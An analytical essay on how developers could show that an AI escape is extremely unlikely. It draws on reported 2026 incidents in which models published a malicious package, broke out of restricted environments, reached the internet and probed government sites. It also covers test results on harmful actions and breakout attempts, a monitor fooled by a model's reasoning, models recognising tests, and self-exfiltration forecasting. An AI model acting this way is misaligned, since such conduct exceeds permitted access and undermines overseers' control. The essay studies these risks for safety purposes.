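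Each time developers reject a model after testing and try again, they select a little more strongly for models that pass the tests, whether or not those models are aligned. According to the essay, the size of this problem depends on how common misalignment is to begin with. For example, suppose the audits catch 95 per cent of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one, and each attempt is independent.

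| Attempts that produce a misaligned model | Average attempts until one passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 4.8% |
| 90% | 6.9 | 31% |
| 99% | 17 | 83% |

The same audits are reassuring in the first row and nearly useless in the last. A developer that needs many attempts should therefore have less trust in the model that finally passes. *Putting up Bumpers* accepts a version of this argument and says that a developer whose attempts keep failing in the same way should change its plans.

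The essay recommends that researchers test the audits too, by building a deliberately misaligned model and trying to get it past them. If it gets through, the developer has found a weakness. If it doesn't, the evidence for safety is only indirect, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

In 2025 the essay reported essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release would clearly have missed. The incidents of 2026 tested whether that was still true.

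### Anthropic's re-creation of its worst incident

Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Claude Mythos 5 showed when it published a malicious software package. The audits had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets.

After the incident, Anthropic built such an exercise in a simulated internet. An AI auditor ran it and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted how many of 150 runs contained at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into someone else's system. In a second set of tests, models had ordinary programming work that they could not finish without probing or breaking the boundary of their restricted environment. The table lists the models roughly from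 oldest to newest.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to break out during programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These results support *Putting up Bumpers* in one respect. A tendency that appears in 82 per cent of runs is easy to detect once somebody builds the right test, so the problem was that nobody had tested the situation, not that the tendency was skilfully hidden. But the results also fit Yudkowsky's warning, because developers have to think of a situation before they can test it.

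The two newest models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise, but no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7. Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly there, so part of the apparent progress is a return to earlier levels. The improvement is clearer in the breakout tests.

Anthropic is cautious about the exact rates, which are probably higher because an auditor was provoking the model. The models also took severely harmful actions only when they concluded that something about the situation was fake, and in these tests they were right. Nobody knows how they would behave if they were sure everything was real.

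Anthropic also cannot credit the incident for the improvement. It had not closely tracked biased reasoning, the habit of explaining away evidence against continuing, until it analysed the incidents. It attributes the decline of this habit in newer models to training changes it had made for other reasons.

In searching for a cause, Anthropic learned from a choice it had made between two versions of Mythos 5. One had practised on tasks that taught it to accept limits, for instance by rewarding it for giving up when a task was impossible. The other, trained without those tasks, did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, training with more of them reduced severe biased reasoning, although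 Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

A developer can also learn from another company's failure. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its released models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38 per cent of runs. This suggests that rewarding a model for cheating in training can make such attacks more likely. Developers can act on that finding without waiting for an attack of their own.

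### What the companies paused and changed

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It then required its strictest security for all work on Astra, a new model that it thought might have a critical level of hacking ability. Many Astra projects stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning.

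*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses Anthropic's own pauses in AI testing and training. According to OODA Loop, the company stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests of them, and suspended some riskier training tasks for several weeks. By 1 September most of this training had resumed, but some high-risk tasks were still on hold pending a manual review or better monitoring. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its restricted environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

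OpenAI later had at least one more incident. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it contained the incident, and it again paused training of its most capable models. A configuration error had also given Anthropic's models internet access in the cases it disclosed in July, so other developers already knew about this kind of mistake.

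Other cases came to light at about the same time but had happened earlier. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes incidents from the summer in which OpenAI agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The fourth break-in that Anthropic disclosed in September had happened in January. These cases show that the companies had missed earlier failures, not that their new safeguards had failed.

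OpenAI used the second pause to produce failures on purpose by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

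The Straits Times reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a trial review earlier in the year, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since repaired all the flaws that affected safeguards on its released products, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

Both companies gave up some development time after failures that had done limited damage, which is evidence against the most pessimistic view of institutions. But the pauses were short, and much of the work went into isolation and monitoring. Condon says OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again.

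### When a near miss helps

A near miss can prevent a later disaster only if somebody notices it. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up on a broken task, but a mistake in the set-up stopped it from doing so, and it then reached the internet. According to Anthropic, it used the same unintended connection that a later model found in one of the other incidents. If Anthropic had noticed in January, it could have closed that connection and checked the same partner's other tests before the three later incidents.

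The developer must also interpret the failure correctly. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. The incident exposed a flaw in the monitor as well as in the model, and Anthropic could have missed the monitor's flaw if it had repaired only the internet connection.

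A near miss is most useful when it has the same causes as the critical failure developers want to prevent. The 2026 incidents closely resemble one kind of escape, in which a reckless agent finds an open connection and sends out something it should not. Better isolation and more cautious models would make that less likely, whether the agent was sending a software package or a set of weights.

Anthropic's four cases resemble a deliberate takeover much less, because it found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with one another or tried to evade oversight. A model that behaves well only until it can take over would give developers different evidence, or none. Yudkowsky compares the problem to testing whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by first lending them ten, which they know is not worth stealing.

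Having more near misses does not help if the critical failure would have a different cause. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that it would have the same cause as the near misses, and that each near miss has a 25 per cent chance of leading to a repair in time. After ten near misses, the chance of at least one repair is about 94 per cent, but the chance that a repair prevents the critical failure is only about 47 per cent. No number of near misses could raise the chance of prevention above 50 per cent.

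Experiments can supply some of the missing evidence by creating failures that have not yet happened. In August 2026, Anthropic had Claude develop ways to reduce known alignment failures, with encouraging results. But Anthropic cautioned that some failures may be so rare or so new that no benchmark exists for them, and catastrophic failures may be both rare and new.

Finally, a developer needs time to act before it builds or deploys a more dangerous model. OpenAI could repair known security flaws in 11 days. Changing a model's tendencies can take longer, because the developer has to find a likely cause, retrain the model and check that the change holds in new situations. If the developer keeps training stronger models in the meantime, it may replace the model before it finishes the repair.

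## How can anyone show that a failure will almost never happen?

A developer that has fixed every failure it knows about still has to show that an escape is very unlikely. Even a very long run of tests without an escape proves little about very rare failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a model has n opportunities to take a catastrophic action in tests and never takes it. If its true failure rate is p per trial and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is the one for which

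(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, that limit is about one in 1,000. If the developer sees one failure, the 3 rises to about 4.7.

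Testers may also miss failures. If they notice each one with probability d, visible failures occur at a rate of p × d, and the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(nd).

If they notice only one failure in five, 3,000 apparently clean trials support a limit of just one in 200.

For a system that runs continuously, engineers count hours of operation instead of trials. To show that it fails at most once in a billion hours, they need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years.

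### What engineers concluded about critical software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that such software would fail on average once in ten billion hours, so engineers testing a single copy would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but budgets rarely allowed more than ten.

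They then examined two possible shortcuts. One is to track how a program improves as programmers remove bugs, and extend the trend. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. But the remaining bugs are the rare ones, which take longest to appear. For the six programs in that experiment, finding just the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

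The other shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes, much as copies of one AI model share dispositions. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

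Testing may not reveal the problem either. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that joint failures occur once in ten million hours. Engineers who tested for a century would most likely see no joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers had to either relax the requirements or give up on demonstrating them by experiment.

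Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a clean run of t₀ hours. On their assumptions, the chance that the system lasts another t hours without failure is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a 10 per cent chance of running another 9,000. To have a 50 per cent chance of running another billion hours without a failure, it must already have run a billion without one.

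A good development method adds limited confidence. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, then by their formula the chance that the next one is also reliable enough is 11 in 12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance that it is not. Combining this evidence with a long failure-free test helps only modestly.

Littlewood and Strigini argued that engineers who built extremely reliable software would not know they had succeeded until people had used it for a very long time. They did not deny that such software exists. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

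### Cheap trials, doubtful tests

AI developers don't need to wait centuries, because they can run many copies of a model at once in simulation. The table shows how many failure-free trials the rule of three requires, and their cost at a hypothetical price of one cent per trial.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials if testers see every failure | Clean trials if they see one in five | Cost if they see every failure |
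|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 | $30 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 15 million | $30,000 |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 15 billion | $30 million |
| One in 100 billion | 300 billion | 1.5 trillion | $3 billion |

A large company could afford the tests in the first three rows at that price. The last row shows the failure rate needed to keep the total risk under 1 per cent over a billion opportunities. Testing for that rate would be expensive even with short exchanges, and a trial in which an agent works for hours would cost far more than a cent.

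Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that cheap computing now let engineers simulate very extensive testing of conventional software, so more of the doubt concerned the test set-up and the method of judging the results. They also objected to being read as setting a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

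For AI, the main doubt is that the tests may not resemble real use. The rule of three treats the trials as a random sample of the opportunities the model will meet. Suppose the model always fails on a kind of opportunity that makes up one in a million real cases but never appears in the tests. Its true failure rate is then one in a million, but after a billion clean trials the rule would put the rate at three in a billion or less. More trials of the same sort would lower that limit further without changing the true rate.

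Unlike most machines, AI models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which makes it harder to show that they will almost never fail. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where guessing earns 0.5 and perfect sorting earns 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92.

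If recognizing a test changes what a model does, the test could make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model might behave well because it suspects that someone is watching. But in Anthropic's re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, models took severely harmful actions only after concluding that something about the situation was fake. Tests like that could overstate how dangerous a model is when it believes its situation is real.

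Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of its tests, and its behaviour in those tests is no evidence of how it behaves in real use. A million clean trials then count as only 100,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from three in a million to three in 100,000. If the model would act only when it was certain the situation was real, the number of useful trials might be zero.

In guidelines published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI advises developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set blocking thresholds, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A low measured rate of recognition would be reassuring only if the measurement also caught models that recognise a test without mentioning it.

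### Forecasting from near misses

A model with a one-in-ten chance of giving a dangerous answer will usually pass a single pass-or-fail trial, and so will a model with a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones and colleagues therefore estimated the chance of a dangerous answer to each query, either by sampling many answers to that query or by reading the probability that the model assigned to a particular dangerous answer.

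They then took the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extended the trend to a larger number of queries. Their method assumes that the logarithm of the highest risk follows a power law. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-100-million chance of producing the bad answer, or 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in queries has halved the exponent. If it keeps halving, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a chance of 10⁻², and the riskiest of 100,000 a chance of one in ten. A developer could foresee that danger from the first 1,000 queries, even if none of them had produced a bad answer.

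To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and compared forecasts from small samples with the results for larger ones. The method underestimated the highest risk, which is the more dangerous kind of error, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

The researchers also applied the forecasting method to self-exfiltration. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, many sets of background instructions, such as a role as a health assistant. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to move its weights or other important information elsewhere. Other questions tested whether it would seek power or resist shutdown. Across all three kinds of question, the forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05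 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The forecast error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most to a developer, where no instructions in the small sample had made the bad choice more likely than not.

Choosing an option in a quiz is very different from copying a file of weights, and Jones and colleagues caution that quiz answers might not reflect behaviour in open-ended tasks. Later queries could also differ from the test queries if attackers adapt to the model or customers find new uses for it.

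Forecasting can greatly reduce the number of trials a developer needs, but only if there is a trend in which some queries come closer to failure than others. Catastrophic actions may show no such trend, because a model could behave well until it meets one particular kind of opportunity.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Even a careful estimate of a very low risk may rest on a flawed argument, as Bostrom warned. Ord and colleagues, from whom he took the point, write X for the catastrophe and A for the event that the argument is sound, and split the total risk in two:

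P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, weighted by the chance that it is. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, weighted by the chance of a flaw. In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and in that case the risk is one in 1,000. The total is

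10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. This is 1,000 times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes flaws in the background theory, in the model of the particular case and in the calculations. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists understood the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Calculation errors also occur in hospitals, where staff get doses wrong in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of cases, although they know that lives may depend on them.

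Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. Physicists once estimated that an American particle collider had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of destroying the Earth by creating an exotic form of matter. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the argument had a 0.3 per cent chance of containing at least one.

The collider's safety case was flawed because it counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without considering that nobody could have observed the Earth if it had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw was harmless, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

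When a risk estimate is already close to zero, almost any error in it means that the true risk is higher. For ordinary risks, Ord and colleagues accept that an error could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. They also allow for errors in their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and people should take the report's figure at face value, the estimate in the example rises to about one in ten million, still 100 times the report's figure.

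The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. If that risk were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the second term would shrink to one in a billion.

The safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, at the European laboratory CERN, used several arguments to address critics' fears that the machine would create a black hole. It first argued that any such black hole would quickly evaporate, and then that a black hole that didn't evaporate would fit poorly with known physics. Finally, it argued that if dangerous black holes could form, cosmic rays would have made them inside dense stars and destroyed the stars long ago. Each later argument partly protects against an error in the earlier ones.

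### Arguing that a model lacks the ability

If a model could not escape even when trying its hardest, its intentions would not matter. This argument could cover situations that nobody has tested, because a model without the necessary skill would fail in those too. Ability is also easier to test for than inclination, because testers can tell the model to attempt the task, give it good tools and train it not to refuse. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which re-examines how developers argue that frontier AI (the most capable models) is safe, cites an existing template for such an "inability argument" about cyberattacks.

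Failing a dangerous task in tests is not enough to show that a model will almost never succeed at it. If a model fails all 100 attempts, its success rate could still be up to 3 per cent by the rule of three, which is far too high if the model could make thousands of attempts. The argument is much stronger if the model also fails at considerably easier versions of the task, since that leaves a safety margin. Even then, the testers may have overlooked a better way to use the model, or the model may have underperformed on purpose.

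Inability arguments also go out of date. One based on Claude Opus 4.5's low success rate in the replication tests would not have covered Opus 4.6 three months later. The argument can stop holding even for an unchanged model if somebody gives the model better tools. By late 2026, inability was already hard to argue for the strongest models, because OpenAI's agents had broken out of the company's research environments in drills.

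### Limiting what a model can reach

If no connection leads from a developer's computers to the outside world, a model running there cannot send its weights out over the network, however capable it is. This kind of evidence does not depend on the model's intentions or on whether it recognises tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) concludes that OpenAI should train frontier models without live internet access. The company has cut whole groups of machines off from the internet and has its strongest models try to get out.

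Where a connection has to exist, its capacity sets a calculable limit on how fast data can leave. A one-terabyte file takes about 12 days to leave at one megabyte per second and about three years at ten kilobytes per second. Errors are more likely in the assumptions than in the arithmetic. These times hold only if the limit covers every route out and nobody can make the file much smaller.

The internet connection left open by mistake in Anthropic's tests shows how such an argument fails in practice. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that developers should not rely on isolation alone for highly capable models. Limiting what the model can access also does little to stop an insider from walking out with a disk.

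A model is hardest to isolate when people want to use it. OpenAI relies heavily on isolation during training, when the company is least sure of the model's alignment, and relies more on alignment and other controls as the model gains broader access. The argument from physical limits is therefore strongest before anyone outside the company can use the model.

Engineers have long preferred barriers that they can analyse separately from the complicated system behind them. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the wider system around a computer so that its software doesn't have to be extraordinarily reliable, and putting the critical protections in separate, simple parts. A disconnected cable is about as simple as a protection can be. Software rules that block most network traffic are more complicated, and engineers can misconfigure them in more ways.

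### Formal proof

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody would think to test. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a family of methods that aim for this kind of assurance. The methods need a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a precise specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification within that model.

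They point out that critical infrastructure has to meet high safety standards. Some AI systems may soon be at least as critical, so they argue that those systems should meet standards at least as strict. Above some threshold of risk or capability, they think developers should have to show that their systems are safe. They also think their methods could plausibly produce systems that have safety guarantees and still compete with AI systems that have none.

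Littlewood and Strigini had raised two objections to proof three decades earlier. The first was that people and proof-checking programs make mistakes, though they expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly. The second, more fundamental objection was that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. An engineer could prove that a program never sends data through any connection in the description, but the program might still send data through a connection the description left out.

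In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof assumed, among other things, that the hardware worked correctly. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that the tools had improved but complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

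The case for proof therefore depends heavily on what developers try to prove. To guarantee that an AI system will never cause serious harm, they would need a reliable mathematical model of people and societies, which nobody has. Proving that a small program passes only permitted messages out of a closed system is much closer to what engineers have already done. Such a proof would help prevent escape even if the model inside could not be verified, but it would not show that the permitted messages were harmless.

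### Safety cases

A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim, for example that the chance of an escape during a training run is below one in 10,000. It splits this into smaller claims about the model's abilities, its behaviour and the barriers around it, and gives evidence for each. Reviewers can see which assumptions the conclusion depends on and challenge them one at a time.

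The arguments in a safety case back one another up only if they would fail for different reasons. If developers tested a barrier only by having the model attack it, a model that hid its ability would undermine both the argument that it lacks the ability and the argument that the barrier works.

A safety case also has to state how confident people should be in its claims. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that people can rarely be certain of a claim about safety or reliability, and that expert judgement will remain an important part of safety cases.

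Even a small doubt about a safety claim can raise the overall chance of failure far above the claimed figure. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure that a system's chance of failure is below one in 100,000, but does not know how high it would be if that claim were wrong. In the worst case, the system would then be certain to fail, so the overall chance of failure could be just over 1 per cent. To support an overall figure of one in 10,000 under the same worst-case assumption, the expert would have to be more than 99.99 per cent sure of the original claim.

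OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. They do not cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines combine alignment training, containment and monitoring, and describe safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each increase in capability brings new complexity.

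By mid-November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model had to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A company that reviews its own case may want it to succeed, and Ord and colleagues warn that people tend to reach the answer they hope for. They recommend that one team estimate the risk, another try to demonstrate it, and the two repeatedly criticize each other's work.

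## How strict are the standards in other fields and in AI?

A safety case argues that a risk is low enough, so somebody first has to decide what level is acceptable. Regulators in some older fields have set a maximum probability for their worst failures, while others rely on strict precautions. AI companies and lawmakers mostly ask for precautions and reports, and none of the main frameworks and laws sets a maximum probability for an escape.

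### Civil aircraft

American and European regulators require any failure that would probably destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable". They interpret this as a chance of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. They also forbid designs in which a single fault could cause such a failure, however rare the fault.

The number comes from past accidents. Airliners had been having about one serious accident in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore allowed system failures to cause one catastrophe in ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

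10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The figure of 100 was a round guess. If one type of aircraft flies 100 million hours in total, each of these failures has about a 10 per cent chance of ever happening. If all 100 failures were exactly as likely as the limit allows, about ten aircraft would crash.

Regulators do not apply the number to software, because nobody can count the errors left in a program. Instead, they require stricter development and checking for software whose failure would be more dangerous.

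Airlines now have well under one fatal accident per million flights, but a wrong assumption can keep a dangerous design from facing the strictest standard. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would react correctly within seconds, so it rated a false activation as less than catastrophic. As a result, the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe did not apply. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the US regulator estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

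### Nuclear weapons

In 1968 the US Department of Defense set two limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation. It had to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and handling, and below one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire.

The United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons at the time. If each one only just met the first limit, the chance that any would ever detonate in normal conditions was about 0.003 per cent. The second limit is looser because accidents are rarer than ordinary handling, though the department later listed 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980.

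In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One bomb deployed its parachute and went through several of its arming steps. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety specialist at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' electrical systems, concluded that one low-voltage switch had prevented a detonation. He thought a short circuit during the break-up could have closed it. A weapon that depended on such a switch could hardly have met a limit of one in a million on the chance of accidental detonation.

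Sandia's engineers then changed the design so that safety depended less on switches working as intended. They put the detonation circuits behind barriers, with "strong links" that close only on a signal too complex to arise by accident. They also added "weak links", components that a fire destroys before the strong links fail, so a burning bomb can no longer detonate. Engineers can test whether the weak links fail first in an oven, without having to burn a million bombs.

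No American weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. That record is partly luck, because weapons built before the new designs stayed in service for decades after 1968.

### Other planets

Microbes from Earth could ruin the search for life on another planet, and could multiply there until no one could remove them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid harmful contamination. COSPAR, an international scientific committee, turns that duty into guidelines, which space agencies apply to their missions.

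In the 1960s COSPAR aimed to keep the chance of contaminating Mars below one in 1,000 over the whole period of exploration, and space agencies divided that risk among their missions. NASA baked its two Viking landers at over 110 °C for about 30 hours before launching them in 1975. For missions to Jupiter's moon Europa, which may have an ocean under its ice, the limit is now one in 10,000 per mission. In 2003 NASA steered its Galileo probe into Jupiter so that it could never hit Europa.

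To calculate the risk of contaminating Mars, scientists had to estimate the chance that a microbe from Earth would grow there. They had little evidence, and their estimates differed enormously. In 1984 COSPAR largely gave up the calculation and adopted rules based on the type of mission. A lander that is not looking for life may now carry at most 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, which technicians can estimate with swabs.

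Nobody has found contamination on another planet, but nobody has searched thoroughly, so this is only weak evidence that there is none. The record on bringing material back to Earth is poor. NASA planned to quarantine the first astronauts to walk on the Moon in case they carried lunar microbes. But after their capsule landed in the Pacific in 1969, the recovery team opened the hatch in the open air, so the quarantine would have failed to contain any microbes from the Moon.

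### Pathogen laboratories

Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses and bacteria have no general numerical limit on escapes. Regulators assign each kind of work to one of four biosafety levels and set the precautions for each. At the highest level, staff work in sealed cabinets or in suits with their own air supply, and the laboratory filters the air it releases.

An escaped germ can copy itself, which makes these laboratories the closest comparison to an escaped model. Their record is also the worst of the four fields:

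- In 1978 smallpox infected Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England. She was the last person known to die of the disease.
- After the SARS outbreak ended in 2003, the virus infected staff at laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. The Beijing cases spread to other people, and one died.
- In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a drain at the Pirbright site in England and infected cattle on nearby farms.

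At Pirbright, the government department that licensed the site was also a major customer for its research. Later reviews recommended a more independent regulator.

Officials have tried to estimate the chance of pathogens escaping from individual laboratories. In 2010 an official assessment of a planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas implied about a 70 per cent chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection within 50 years. After designers improved the building and analysts revised their method, a second assessment in 2012 put the chance at 0.11 per cent, more than 600 times lower, but independent reviewers doubted the new figure.

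### What AI lacks

| Condition | How it helped other fields | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known physics | Engineers can predict when metal will crack, a component will melt or heat will kill a microbe | Nobody can reliably predict from a model's weights what it will do in a new situation |
| Redundancy | An airliner can lose one hydraulic system and keep flying on another | Developers can build separate barriers, but copies of a model share their flaws |
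| Independent regulators | Agencies can refuse to certify an aircraft or can close a laboratory | American and European laws do not require a regulator to approve a model before release |
| Investigation of near misses | Official investigators have a legal right to an airline's records and the wreckage | Outside investigators such as METR work by invitation |

The lack of a predictive theory is the hardest gap to make up for. A bomb's weak link will fail in a fire whatever the enemy or the crew intends, but a model may behave differently because it is being tested. The closest AI equivalent to a weak link is a simple barrier, such as a missing network connection.

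Governments could provide the other conditions much sooner. In the United States, pilots and mechanics have been able to report their own near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976. NASA does not regulate airlines, so they have less to fear from reporting to it. AI companies disclosed some of their 2026 incidents in detail, but the companies decided what to investigate first and which outsiders to give access.

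Laboratories had regulators, backup equipment and well-understood germs, yet germs still escaped, often because somebody made a mistake or a part wore out. Precautions work only while people maintain them, and an AI company that moves servers, grants new permissions and trains new models every week has many chances to undo one by accident.

### What the AI companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework whose current version took effect on 8 July. It separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own, because stopping while less careful companies continued might make the world less safe.

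One recommendation covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. Developers should make "a strong argument" that these systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage that nobody notices. The standard's aim resembles "not even once", but it specifies no probability, and Anthropic expects to meet it without guaranteeing that it will.

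Under the policy, Anthropic promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported in February that this replaced a stricter promise to delay development that might be dangerous, regardless of what competitors did.

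In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls Anthropic's policy a plan of action and argues that nothing in it is a binding commitment, since the company can change it at any time. That is a fair point about outcomes, but while the policy lasts it does bind Anthropic to some procedures, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months and showing an unredacted copy to at least 200 employees.

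The reports describe the level of risk in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not detected is "very unlikely". It separately concludes, about threats that nobody could reverse, that catastrophic harm from Anthropic's internal use of AI "is likely to be mitigated". Such phrases are hard to compare with a figure like one in a billion. American intelligence analysts, for example, use "very unlikely" for a chance of 5 to 20 per cent.

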